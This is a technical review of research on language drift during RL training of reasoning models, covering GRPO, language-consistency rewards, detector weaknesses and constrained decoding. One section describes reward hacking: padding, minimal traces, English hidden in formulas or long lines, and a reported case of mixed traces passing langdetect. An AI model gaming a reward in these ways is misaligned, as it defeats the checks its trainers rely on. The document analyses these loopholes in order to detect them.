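Park and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on GSM8K translated into Ukrainian. On held-out questions, the Ukrainian share of the model's words fell from 82.9% to 0.3%, and its accuracy rose by 17.1 percentage points to 70.9%. Most of the language change happened between about steps 100 and 250, when accuracy also rose sharply. Examples include an incorrect Ukrainian response from step 100 and a correct English response from step 200.

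The timing suggests that the model became more accurate by reasoning in English, but only a test that controls the language could establish this. The coincidence is visible only with closely spaced checkpoints. If the researchers had saved the model every 500 steps, the whole change would have fallen between the first two measurements.

Other models and languages gave very different results. The table shows the share of words in the target language on GSM8K before and after training. The brackets give the change in accuracy in percentage points.

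| Language | OLMo-2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 75.8% → 0.3% (+34.3) | 95.5% → 94.1% (+7.4) | 92.3% → 92.9% (+1.3) |
| Japanese | 86.2% → 2.3% (+45.4) | 97.0% → 96.4% (+6.6) | 96.5% → 95.8% (+7.5) |
| Korean | 93.7% → 14.3% (+39.9) | 90.5% → 82.4% (+14.5) | 96.7% → 94.3% (+3.5) |
| Thai | 81.7% → 1.4% (+27.2) | 94.2% → 84.1% (+16.3) | 87.2% → 8.3% (+31.7) |
| Ukrainian | 75.8% → 0.3% (+37.8) | 82.9% → 0.3% (+17.1) | 98.8% → 99.3% (+4.9) |

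OLMo's Chinese and Ukrainian shares are identical, which may be a copying error, but OLMo abandoned the target language in all five runs. Llama did so only in Ukrainian and Qwen only in Thai. Park and colleagues report the worst drift in Thai and Ukrainian, and attribute the pattern to the amount of pretraining text in each language. That can't be the whole explanation, since Llama kept to Thai and Qwen kept to Ukrainian.

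The share of English before training may better explain which runs collapsed. Llama's only collapse was in Ukrainian, where 16.0% of its words were English at the start, compared with 2.8% to 8.8% in its other four languages. Qwen's was in Thai, where it began with 9.4% English, compared with 0.7% to 7.9% in the others. Qwen's starting accuracy was similar in Thai (36.6%), Japanese (35.6%) and Ukrainian (34.8%), so it doesn't explain why only the Thai run collapsed. The link between initial English and collapse fits the earlier argument that a model must sample English traces before a reward can make them more common. But word shares combine whole English traces with scattered English terms, and scattered terms give the reward little to select. The share of traces entirely in English before training would be a better predictor to test.

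Accuracy can rise without a change of language. Llama gained 16.3 points in Thai while 84.1% of its words remained Thai, almost as much as it gained in Ukrainian by switching to English. Larger models also differed in how much they switched. Training on Korean reduced OLMo-2-7B's Korean share from 82.3% to 0.2%, while Llama-3.1-8B gained 7.9 points in accuracy and its Korean share fell only from 97.1% to 92.4%.

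### Difficulty and sampling settings

Qwen abandoned Korean only when Park and colleagues added harder problems. With the easier problems alone, the Korean share changed by only 0.3 points between 1,000 and 2,000 updates. With the harder problems, accuracy after 2,000 updates was 4.4 points higher on GSM8K and 19.6 points higher on MATH500. When Park and colleagues instead used supervised fine-tuning on Korean solutions to the same combination of problems, 96.8% of the model's words remained Korean. Hard problems therefore don't cause drift under every training method, although supervised fine-tuning gave the model Korean solutions to copy.

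The sampling settings used in training also matter. Temperature controls how randomly each token is chosen, and lower values favour the most probable tokens. Top-p restricts the choice to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Park and colleagues repeated the Ukrainian run with lower values of both, and also with questions in other languages added.

| Change to the Ukrainian run | Accuracy on GSM8K | Ukrainian words | English words |
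|---|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0) | 70.9% | 0.3% | 96.8% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 65.6% | 81.2% | 16.0% |
| Top-p 0.8 | 64.2% | 81.9% | 11.2% |
| Top-p 0.6 | 63.5% | 80.6% | 15.0% |
| Korean questions added | 72.1% | 0.0% | 98.7% |
| Korean, Chinese and English questions added | 63.5% | 79.6% | 19.0% |

Lowering the temperature modestly was enough to prevent the collapse, presumably because the model sampled fewer English traces. The paper does not list the decoding settings for its held-out tests, so they might have changed too. Such a change is unlikely to explain the result, because a model that writes 0.3% Ukrainian at a temperature of 1.0 would hardly write 81% at 0.8 without different training.

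Previous training on reasoning traces does not necessarily stop a model from shifting away from the language of its problems. Park and colleagues also applied GRPO on Korean problems to a Qwen model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1's traces, and the share of Korean in its output fell steeply during training.

### A Greek model that kept its language

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found no such drift in a Greek model. They had already fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to reason in the language of the question. They then applied GRPO with rewards for a correct answer, the requested answer format and finishing within the token limit, but none for language. On Greek questions, the share of traces whose letters were at least 90% Greek was 97.98% before GRPO and 98.22% after it.

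The difference is 12 of 5,156 traces, which is within sampling error. A control run with the same questions and number of steps but random rewards ended at 98.06%. This control would have shown a change caused by the training procedure itself rather than by rewarding correct answers.

The two studies began from different positions.

| | Llama-3.2-3B, Ukrainian | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Greek |
|---|---|---|
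| Target language before training | 82.9% of words | 98.0% of traces at least 90% Greek |
| Accuracy before training | 53.8% | 73.7% |
| Training questions | Ukrainian | Greek and English, with some instructions to use the other language |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Target language after training | 0.3% of words | 98.2% of traces at least 90% Greek |

Several of these differences could have protected Greek. The model rarely used another language on Greek questions, so RL had few English traces to reinforce. The lower temperature would have made those traces even rarer, and in Llama's Ukrainian runs, lowering the temperature was enough by itself to prevent the collapse. Training on English questions as well may have helped, since the model also kept writing in Ukrainian in the run that trained on questions in four languages.

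English may also have offered little advantage in accuracy. In an earlier experiment, Kirouane and Petrocheilos gave a fine-tuned model the same questions and varied only the language of its trace. Accuracy differed by 1.4 points, which was within the noise. When success rates are that close, GRPO's advantage formula barely reinforces English traces. The 1,536-token limit, however, probably favoured English, because unfinished responses received no correctness reward and Greek needs more than twice as many tokens per word.

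The training was also brief, with 2,000 prompts and eight responses to each. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which updates only a small set of added parameters, and ran each version once. They evaluated only the final checkpoint, so they cannot rule out a temporary drift in language during training. The result shows that a reward without a language term does not always erode a well-established reasoning language, but it is unclear which of the differences from Llama mattered.

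### A series measured by the share of mixed responses

Li and colleagues measured a longer series, using the published checkpoints from *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025). *Tina* applied GRPO with LoRA to a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues gave each checkpoint English problems from MATH500 and measured the share of responses that switched between English and Chinese at least once. That share rose from 25% before training to 100% after 1,800 steps, and was still 100% after 2,400.

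The percentages suggest about 64 responses per checkpoint. The published average scores also fit this if an answer could earn half marks, so the counts, intervals and overall scores below are based on that total.

| Step | Responses with a switch | Share | Approximate 95% interval | Average score, all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 25.0% | 14–36% | 0.32 |
| 400 | 42 | 65.6% | 54–77% | 0.48 |
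| 600 | 37 | 57.8% | 46–70% | 0.55 |
| 800 | 47 | 73.4% | 63–84% | 0.62 |
| 1,200 | 55 | 85.9% | 77–94% | 0.56 |
| 1,800 | 64 | 100% | 94–100% | 0.69 |
| 2,400 | 64 | 100% | 94–100% | 0.69 |

The rise from the first checkpoint to the last is far too large to be sampling error, but the dip at step 600 could easily be. The intervals treat the responses as independent. If the 64 responses were instead eight samples for each of eight problems, with a correlation of 0.5 between samples for the same problem, the interval for the starting model would widen to about 2–48%.

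The sample may also be unrepresentative. The starting model scored only 0.32 on average, whereas Wang and colleagues measured its accuracy on MATH500 at 82.6%. Harder problems, a shorter token limit or a different scoring rule could each explain the gap. The amount of mixing is also surprising, because Li and colleagues found no switches on the English problems in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. The smaller model may just mix more, but checking the flagged responses by hand would show whether the detector is at fault.

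A larger sample would have cost little. Wang and colleagues report that evaluating one checkpoint on six sets of problems, including all of MATH500, took about an hour on a processor that rented for about $1 an hour, so anyone could repeat the series on the full set of problems.

### Separating switching from trace length

The share of responses with a switch has another weakness, which is that it depends on how long the responses are. Suppose a model switches at a constant average rate of r times per 1,000 tokens, and the switches are independent. The probability that a trace of L tokens contains at least one is

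P = 1 − exp(−rL / 1,000)

At 0.2 language switches per 1,000 tokens, 33% of 2,000-token traces contain a switch, compared with 80% of 8,000-token traces. If training lengthened traces from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, the share of mixed traces would more than double even if the switching rate stayed the same.

Changing the test questions can also change the share of traces that contain a language switch. QwQ-32B-Preview's responses to Chinese problems averaged about 2,090 tokens on MATH500 and 11,090 on AIME 2024, a set of harder competition problems. At the same switching rate, 34% of traces of the shorter length would contain a switch, compared with 89% of traces of the longer length.

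Li and colleagues don't report the length of the responses in their checkpoint series, so length may explain part of the increase, but probably not all of it. Under the constant-rate formula, a rise from 25% to 95% would require traces to become about ten times as long. Even if the true starting share was 36%, the top of its interval, traces would have to become nearly seven times as long.

Dividing the total number of switches by the total number of tokens removes the simplest form of the problem. But switches usually come in pairs, into a language and back out, and a trace that has switched once may be more likely to switch again. A few traces with many insertions can dominate the total. An alternative is to count only the first switch in each trace:

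first-switch rate = traces with a switch / tokens written before the first switch

A trace without a switch adds all its tokens to the denominator but nothing to the numerator. The example below applies the measure to 100 traces of each length, with the same underlying rate.

| | Traces of 2,000 tokens | Traces of 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with a switch | 33 | 80 |
| Total tokens before a first switch | 165,000 | 399,000 |
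| First switches per 1,000 tokens | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Counted words can replace tokens if the comparison involves different tokenizers or languages.

A rate still depends partly on length. QwQ-32B-Preview, for example, had a slightly higher switching rate in longer responses. If models switch more readily late in a trace, longer traces will have a higher overall rate even if behaviour at each point is unchanged. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had a similar problem when measuring repetitive loops. Their measures remained strongly correlated with trace length after they divided by it, so they decided to drop or redefine any measure whose correlation with length was 0.6 or more in either direction.

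Researchers can reduce the effect of trace length by comparing the same part of each trace, such as the first 1,000 words, on the same questions. If the later checkpoint mixes languages more within those words, longer traces are not the reason. Changes after the first 1,000 words need a separate comparison, limited to questions on which both checkpoints wrote traces of similar length.

### Seed noise and small accuracy costs

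Two training runs with the same data and settings can end with different accuracies. A random seed determines the order of the training data and the starting values of any added parameters. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, but they used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

| Seed | Accuracy score | Responses without the requested answer line | Median Greek share of a trace | Trace length |
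|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 10% | 1.00 | 132–152 words in all three runs |
| 43 | 68.7 | 41% | 1.00 | |
| 44 | 76.4 | 3% | 1.00 | |

Accuracy varied by 7.7 points across checkpoints, while the language of the traces did not change. That stability is partly due to the measure, because a median Greek share of 1.00 cannot rise and would fall only if at least half the traces contained other letters. The similar trace lengths are better evidence that the model's way of reasoning was stable.

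The low score came with a large rise in responses without the requested answer line. A model can therefore appear to lose reasoning ability when it has partly stopped answering in the expected format. After the Greek reinforcement learning, responses without the answer line fell from 24.1% to 2.5%, and accuracy rose from 73.7% to 77.2%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos do not claim that accuracy improved, because the 3.5-point difference is well within the variation between seeds.

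Testing on more questions does not remove seed noise. It makes the accuracy of one trained model more precise, but another run could still produce a better or worse model. To detect a true difference of Δ points between two training methods with 90% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs needed for each method is roughly

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28)σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. The three Greek runs give a σ of 4.4 points. Detecting a difference of 6.3 points would then take about 11 runs of each method, and a difference of 3.2 points about 40. A difference of one point would take about 400. Even if σ were only one point, it would take 21.

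Three runs are too few to measure σ well. Its 95% interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points, and σ may be quite different for another model, test or training method. The formula is therefore more useful for planning a study than for dismissing one. But it shows why a single pair of runs cannot establish whether keeping a model in the target language lowers accuracy by one or two points or not at all.

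In the Ukrainian runs, lowering the temperature to 0.8 kept the model in Ukrainian, but its accuracy fell by 5.3 points. If σ were 4.4 here too, the difference between two single runs would have a 95% margin of about 12 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

The other runs make it more plausible that keeping to Ukrainian really lowers scores. The four that kept to Ukrainian scored between 63.5% and 65.6%, while the two that collapsed scored 70.9% and 72.1%. Scores within each group were close even though the runs differed in more than their seeds, which suggests that σ is smaller in this setting. Three further runs that rewarded or filtered for language scored between 62.1% and 63.8%. If language made no difference, the two collapsed runs would take the top two of the nine places by chance one time in 36.

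This comparison is still less reliable than repeating runs with different seeds, because each method changed something besides language. Lower temperatures reduce exploration overall, and adding languages changes the training questions. To measure how much a language reward lowers accuracy, researchers should train with and without it from the same starting checkpoint, use the same set of seeds for both, and report the difference for each seed and an interval for the average difference.

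## Using the consistency score as a training reward

Developers who want to stop language mixing can add the consistency score to the reward. This usually raises the score but also makes it harder to interpret, because reinforcement learning makes any text that earns the reward more likely, including text that scores well without being easier to read.

### DeepSeek's ablation

DeepSeek tested its language-consistency reward in an ablation by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small Qwen model already fine-tuned on reasoning traces, with and without the reward. It did not run this comparison on R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, consistency gradually declined without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, accuracy was comparable on mathematics and slightly lower on coding.

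The paper shows these results as curves, without a table of values. The consistency plot covers scores from 0.86 to 1.00 over about 5,000 steps, so even without the reward the score apparently never fell far below 0.86. This decline is mild compared with that of Llama-3.2-3B, which lost nearly all its Ukrainian. The accuracy plots cover 45% to 62.5% on AIME, the mathematics competition, and 38% to 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. AIME has only 30 problems a year, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so a small loss in mathematics could go unnoticed.

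DeepSeek does not report repeated runs with different seeds, confidence intervals or separate results for Chinese and English questions. The consistency plot is labelled "LC Reward", which suggests that it shows the quantity DeepSeek used for training. DeepSeek justifies the small loss of accuracy by saying that the reward matches human preferences and makes the output more readable, but the ablation includes no reader ratings and no test of what the traces contain. The ablation therefore shows that the reward can keep the consistency score high, with a loss of accuracy that may be small.

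The distilled model was also an easier case than R1-Zero, because DeepSeek had already fine-tuned it on traces filtered to exclude mixed language. The ablation is therefore better evidence that the reward can preserve language consistency than that it can restore it.

### How the weight affects the update

DeepSeek adds the language reward directly to the other rewards and states no weight. A general version of the formula is

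r = c + λf

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, f is the target-language fraction, and λ is the weight of the language reward. Suppose the model samples four traces, one for each combination of correct or wrong and target-language or off-language. With a weight of 0.5, their rewards are 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.56, so the correct off-language trace has an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.56, or about +0.45. The table gives the advantages for other weights.

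| Trace | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, target language | +1.00 | +1.09 | +1.34 | +1.41 | +1.34 |
| Correct, off-language | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.45 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Wrong, target language | −1.00 | −0.90 | −0.45 | 0 | +0.45 |
| Wrong, off-language | −1.00 | −1.09 | −1.34 | −1.41 | −1.34 |

When the consistency score has a weight of 0.5, the update still makes the correct English trace more probable. At a weight of 1, that trace and the wrong target-language trace both have an advantage of zero. Above 1, the update favours the wrong target-language trace over the correct English one.

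Read literally, DeepSeek's formula gives the language reward a weight of 1. If all the traces in a group have target-language fractions between 0.86 and 1.00, the language reward differs by at most 0.14, so every correct answer still outranks every wrong one. The weight becomes a problem when some traces are entirely in another language.

When all the answers in a group are correct or all are wrong, a small weight on the language bonus has the same effect as a large one, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, if four correct traces are divided equally between the two languages, the target-language traces have an advantage of +1 and the others −1, whether the weight is 0.1 or 1. On questions the model never solves, the bonus trains it to write wrong solutions in the target language.

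The weight needed to stop a drift into English depends on the accuracy gap. If English traces succeed with probability p and target-language traces with probability q, their average rewards are p and q + λ. Substituting these into the earlier formula for average advantages shows that the reward favours the target language only if

λ > p − q

Before training, Llama-3.2-3B solved about 80% of GSM8K in English and 54% in Ukrainian. The 26-point gap suggests that a weight of 0.1 on the consistency reward would be too small and 0.5 would be large enough. This is only a rough guide, because the gap varies between questions and the English figure is for questions asked in English.

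### Forms of the reward

Developers have also used rewards that do not rise in proportion to the target-language share. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* compares three methods:

- A proportion reward adds 0.5 times the target-language share of the words.
- A threshold reward adds 0.5 if at least half the words are in the target language and the trace has more than ten tokens outside formulas.
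- Rollout filtering leaves the reward alone but discards any trace that is at least half English and samples a replacement.

Mistral AI gave its reasoning model Magistral a small bonus for responding in the question's language. In the version Zhang and colleagues tested, a correct answer earns 0.9 and matching the language earns 0.1. They consider this too weak and propose a stricter rule for their own model, M-Thinker. If langdetect finds any language other than the question's in the trace or the answer, the response earns −1, even if the answer is correct.

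In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the bonus only for correct answers. A correct response receives 1.1 if enough of its lines are in the target language and 1 otherwise. A wrong response receives 0.1 regardless of language, and a response with the wrong format or excessive repetition receives nothing.

The next table applies these rules to the same four traces. It leaves out an additional reward in M-Thinker, which a later paragraph describes.

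| Method | Advantage of the correct off-language trace | Advantage of the wrong target-language trace |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion or threshold reward, weight 0.5 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| Bonus of 0.1 | +0.88 | −0.88 |
| All-or-nothing penalty | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| Bonus for correct answers only | +0.89 | −1.00 |

The all-or-nothing penalty pushes the model away from English most strongly, but it also rewards wrong answers in the target language. The bonus for correct answers avoids this and has no effect on questions the model never solves. Filtering would remove both off-language traces from the group, so a correct English answer could not be reinforced.

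If a share s of the traces is mostly English, filtering them out requires the model to generate 1/(1 − s) traces on average for each one kept. That is about 1.2 traces when s is 16% and 10 when s is 90%, so filtering adds little sampling only if it begins before the model drifts toward English.

The proportion and threshold rewards score mixed traces differently. Raising the Ukrainian share from 49% to 51% adds 0.01 to the proportion reward but 0.5 to the threshold reward. Raising it from 51% to 100% adds almost 0.25 to the proportion reward and nothing to the threshold reward.

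### Results with Ukrainian word problems

Park and colleagues applied their three methods to Llama-3.2-3B on the Ukrainian version of GSM8K.

| Training | Accuracy | Ukrainian words | English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 82.9% | 16.0% |
| Correctness reward only | 70.9% | 0.3% | 96.8% |
| Proportion reward | 62.5% | 81.6% | 16.4% |
| Threshold reward | 62.1% | 85.0% | 11.9% |
| Rollout filtering | 63.8% | 88.0% | 13.0% |

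Training on correctness alone produced a Ukrainian share of 0.3% and an accuracy of 70.9%, while the three methods produced Ukrainian shares of 82% to 88% and accuracies of 62% to 64%. The three methods mostly preserved the Ukrainian share the model had before training and raised its accuracy by 8 to 10 points, though the proportion reward slightly lowered the Ukrainian share.

The threshold run ended with more Ukrainian than the proportion run, even though a 50% threshold gives no extra reward for going beyond half. The model already wrote mostly Ukrainian, so most of its traces probably earned the full bonus from the start. Park and colleagues describe filtering as the best compromise, but the accuracies differ by only 1.7 points and the runs were not repeated with different seeds, so the ranking could easily change.

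They also tested whether a language reward on mathematics affects other subjects. After training on Korean word problems without the reward, Qwen-2.5-1.5B wrote 71.6% of its words in Korean on general-knowledge questions and had an accuracy of 31.5%. With the reward, the figures were 75.2% and 31.0%. This suggests that the reward modestly improves language consistency outside mathematics, although the model had not drifted far from Korean without it.

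### Results with a small bonus and a strict penalty

Zhang and colleagues compared the small bonus with their strict penalty on the MMATH problems. They used two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained them on questions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. The table gives averages over those languages. "Consistent" means a response passed their langdetect test.

| Training | 1.5B model, consistent | 1.5B model, accuracy | 7B model, consistent | 7B model, accuracy |
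|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 65.9% |
| Bonus of 0.1 | 0.0% | 46.8% | 76.0% | 56.6% |
| M-Thinker, first round | 99.2% | 35.6% | 99.2% | 57.2% |

The bonus had no effect on the smaller model's consistency but worked for the larger one in most languages. The larger model's consistency averaged 76.0%, with scores between 90% and almost 100% in four languages and zero in Korean.

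The accuracy gap may explain the difference between the models. With a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language, the language bonus offsets an accuracy loss of up to 0.1/0.9, or about 11 percentage points. Comparing the accuracies of M-Thinker, which kept to the question's language, and models trained on correctness alone, which did not, gives a rough estimate of the gap. It is about 14 points for the smaller model and 9 for the larger one. In Korean, where the bonus failed on the larger model, it is 13 points.

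The pattern has exceptions. The smaller model stopped reasoning in Portuguese even though the estimated gap there was only about 7 points. M-Thinker also had an extra reward for good reasoning, which makes the gap look smaller.

The same bonus of 0.1 worked much better for Wang and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on worked examples, including 50,000 traces in the five target languages, and then with reinforcement learning. After training with the bonus, 90% to 100% of the lines in the models' traces were in the target language. The models already wrote most of their lines in the target language before reinforcement learning, so there were many target-language traces for the bonus to reinforce.

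M-Thinker's high consistency depends on its penalty. When Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty from the smaller model's training, consistency in the five languages fell from 99.2% to zero and accuracy rose from 35.6% to 50.2%. But they used the same langdetect rule for the penalty and the evaluation, so the 99.2% measures how well the model learned to satisfy that rule. A trace can satisfy it without being entirely in the target language.

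### How a score can rise without better text

Training a model to maximise an imperfect measure can lead to reward hacking, in which the reward rises without the improvement it is supposed to measure. DeepSeek observed this with a different reward, a learned model that scored the helpfulness of answers. As training continued, the helpfulness score rose while performance on programming contests fell, so DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage. It reports no similar check on the language reward.

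A language score can rise in several ways that do not help a reader, and the simplest is padding. A trace with 100 Korean words and 100 English words is 50% Korean. Adding 800 Korean words that repeat the question or announce the next step raises the share to 90% and leaves all the English in place. Wang and colleagues' repetition penalty would catch some padding, such as a line of more than 50 characters that appears at least ten times, but would miss filler with varied wording.

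A model can also earn the reward with a very short trace. If it solves a hard question 10% of the time when it reasons at length in English, its expected reward is 0.1. Under a proportion reward with a weight of 0.5, it would earn 0.5 by writing a single irrelevant Korean sentence followed by a wrong answer. Park and colleagues require at least ten tokens in their threshold reward to prevent such responses, but a model could meet this minimum with one sentence.

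The exclusions create further loopholes. Park and colleagues remove LaTeX before counting words, so an English explanation typed inside a formula would not lower the score. A model could also replace sentences with bare equations. The remaining words might then all be in the target language, but the trace would contain less explanation.

Counting lines allows another kind of padding. A trace with nine Thai lines of five words each and one English line of 155 words is 90% Thai by lines but only 22.5% Thai by words.

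These examples are possible under the formulas. A model could produce any of them without intending to deceive, because the update makes a trace more likely when its reward is higher than those of the others in its group.

### Mixed traces that a detector accepted as Thai

Wang and colleagues found a case of this kind when they reproduced M-Thinker on their own Qwen models. M-Thinker also rewards agreement with a correct English trace for the same question. DeepSeek-V3 compares the two traces and scores the overlap in their intermediate results from 0 to 1. A correct answer that passes the language check earns 1 plus this score. Once all the answers in a group are correct and pass the check, their rewards differ only in the agreement score.

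The reproduced model often mixed many English and Chinese words into traces that were supposed to be in another language. In one example, a Thai question asks for the probability that the reciprocal of a random odd number below 2010 has a terminating decimal. The model reached the correct answer, 1/201, but part of its argument reads "所以 必须 n 自身 เป็น product of powers of 5", or "so n itself must be a product of powers of 5". Three of the words are Chinese, four are English and one is Thai. The trace also includes a few Korean words elsewhere.

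When Wang and colleagues ran langdetect on this response, it returned Thai as the only language, with a probability of 0.9999995. That figure is the probability that Thai is the best single label, not the share of the text that is Thai. Because langdetect multiplies the evidence from each n-gram, even a mixed text can get a value close to 1. For example, if each Thai n-gram is 1,000 times as likely in Thai as in English, and each English n-gram is 100 times as likely in English as in Thai, then the odds for a text with ten of each are ten billion to one in favour of Thai, even though the text is half English.

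Labelling individual lines revealed some of the mixing. On the 4-billion-parameter model, M-Thinker answered 36.5% of the French MMATH problems correctly, but only 10.1% of its responses were correct and had at least 90% of their lines in French. Wang and colleagues also varied the required share of lines. The next table gives the percentage of responses that were correct and met each requirement, averaged over the five languages.

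| Method | At least 80% of lines | At least 95% of lines |
|---|---|---|
| M-Thinker | 38.2% | 22.9% |
| Progressive code-switching | 37.9% | 34.3% |
| Bonus of 0.1 | 31.6% | 27.2% |

M-Thinker has the highest result at the lower threshold and the lowest at the higher one, so it could have ranked either first or last if only one threshold had been used.

Wang and colleagues argue that the agreement reward encouraged M-Thinker to draw on its stronger English and Chinese reasoning, while a few Thai words were enough to pass the detector. This is plausible because the model trained with the 0.1 bonus did not show the same problem, even though its language check also covered the whole response. However, the two methods also differ in other ways, and the experiment did not isolate the agreement reward's effect by removing it from M-Thinker.

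The evidence is also limited because Wang and colleagues were comparing M-Thinker with their own competing method and used different base models from Zhang and colleagues. They present one example in detail and say that such traces occurred "often", but give no rate. The example shows that a badly mixed trace can pass the check, and the line-level results suggest that it was not an isolated case, but neither shows how common such traces were in the original M-Thinker models.

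### A gradual increase and its own loophole

Progressive code-switching raises the language requirement during training. Wang and colleagues first translate 30% of the lines in English traces into the target language and fine-tune the model on the mixed traces. During reinforcement learning, they initially require 10% of the lines to be in the target language. Every 40 steps, they raise the requirement by 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of 95%, if at least 90% of the correct and properly formatted responses meet it.

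Compared with this schedule, a reward that rose directly with the share of target-language lines increased consistency faster but led to lower accuracy throughout training. The researchers suggest that the direct reward pushed the model to change languages before it had learned to reason well in the new one.

Wang and colleagues' final models wrote about 95% to 99% of their lines in the target language. However, this score has the same weakness as M-Thinker's, because they used langdetect on individual lines both to reward the model and to evaluate it. A model could satisfy the requirement by putting a lot of English into one long line.

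Wang and colleagues checked for this by examining the longest line in each response. In four of the five languages, these lines were longer on average than those from any of the other reinforcement-learning methods. In French, they averaged 223 tokens, compared with 184 for the model trained with the 0.1 bonus. Langdetect classified at least 96.7% of the longest lines as being in the target language, and DeepSeek-V3, which was not used to compute this method's reward, classified 0.7% to 1.6% as mixed.

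This is good evidence against the specific loophole Wang and colleagues were looking for. It is weaker evidence about English spread across several medium-length lines, and they do not report how accurately DeepSeek-V3 recognises mixed text.

### Using a second detector and human readers

A consistency score used as a reward needs to be checked with a held-out detector, which plays no part in training and should make different kinds of errors from the reward's detector. If the reward uses langdetect on whole responses, counting letters by script is a good check for Thai, because English and Chinese words lower the share of Thai letters regardless of langdetect's confidence score. Script can't distinguish English from French, so the check for French could run a different classifier on shorter segments.

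Researchers should run both the reward detector and the held-out detector on every checkpoint. If the reward score rises from 80% to 98% while the held-out score stays near 80%, the model has probably learned to satisfy the reward detector. Researchers should also report trace length, repetition and the share of text inside formulas, because padding and excluded text could raise both scores.

People who know the target language and the other languages likely to appear should also read some traces from early and late checkpoints, without knowing which is which. They should mark filler, missing steps, and passages that someone who knew only the target language could not follow. A random sample shows how common these problems are, while an extra sample of the highest-scoring traces is more likely to reveal a loophole in the reward.

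Developers also must not use the held-out detector to choose which checkpoint to keep. If they train ten models and release the one with the highest held-out score, they may select a model that happens to exploit that detector's errors. The final evaluation then needs another detector or a new set of human labels.

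## What accuracy shows when the reasoning language is constrained

Language rewards usually lower accuracy by a few points, but training with each reward also produces a different model, so a drop caused by seed noise or other effects of training can be mistaken for an effect of consistency. To avoid this problem, researchers keep the model and the questions fixed, force the trace into one language, and check whether the answers get worse. They force the language by blocking tokens, instructing the model, or writing the first words of the trace.

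### How token masking works

Let p(v) be the model's probability for token v at a given step. To keep a trace in Chinese, a program lists the allowed tokens, A, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the rest:

q(v) = p(v) / α for tokens in A, where α is the total probability of the tokens in A

Constrained decoding, or token masking, blocks tokens outside the allowed language and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the model gave the allowed tokens a total probability α of 0.1, masking makes each of them ten times as likely. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures the distortion at each step as the divergence between the masked distribution q and the original distribution p, which equals log(1/α). When only Chinese is allowed, the distortion is small where the model was already likely to write Chinese and large where it was likely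 to write English.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that masking does not generally give the same results as selecting the permitted texts from the model's normal output. Suppose a model begins 30% of its sentences with Chinese phrase A, 20% with Chinese phrase B and 50% in English. It normally continues phrase A in English 90% of the time and phrase B in English 10% of the time. Phrase A begins only 14% of the sentences the model normally writes entirely in Chinese, but 60% of those it writes under a mask that blocks English. The mask often leads the model into a sentence it would normally finish in English, so a wrong answer may come from the awkward continuation rather than from weak reasoning in Chinese.

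*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking the final answer cannot lower expected accuracy if the trace stays the same and the mask permits the correct answer. The proof does not extend to masking the trace, because the mask can remove good lines of reasoning along with bad ones. The paper concludes that the effect of masking the trace on accuracy is indeterminate in general, so only experiments can settle it.

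### Forcing QwQ-32B-Preview to reason in Chinese

Li and colleagues masked English tokens while QwQ-32B-Preview solved the Chinese version of MATH500. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 85.0%, a net loss of 28 of the 500 problems. A paired t-test gave p = 0.0017, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

If the test was two-sided and compared individual problems, the p-value also implies that about 54 answers went from right to wrong and about 26 from wrong to right. The mask would then have corrected more than half of the 47 problems that the model originally got wrong. This suggests that the mask disturbed the solutions in both directions but did more harm than good.

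Because Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, a mask changes a response only if it blocks the most probable token at some step. The model had used no English on 22.6% of the Chinese problems, so a mask that blocked only English would leave those responses unchanged. The whole loss in accuracy would then come from the other 387 problems, on which accuracy would have fallen by about seven points. Li and colleagues do not report whether the responses without English stayed the same, which would be an easy test of the mask.

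The check matters because the mask may have blocked algebraic notation as well as English. Text in brackets was exempt, but the published description does not make clear whether the mask blocked variables outside brackets, such as the x in 当 x = 0 时 ("when x = 0").

The result reversed on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in mathematics problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, where the model did better when it could write only Chinese. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model being better at these problems in Chinese, since without a mask it scored 87.7% on the Chinese versions and 84.3% on the English ones. The explanation is plausible, but that gap is only about four problems.

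The MATH500 result is good evidence that this model loses accuracy when this mask confines it to Chinese. It does not show that mixing languages is generally better than using one, since the same mask raised accuracy on another set of mathematics problems.

### Predicting which switches help

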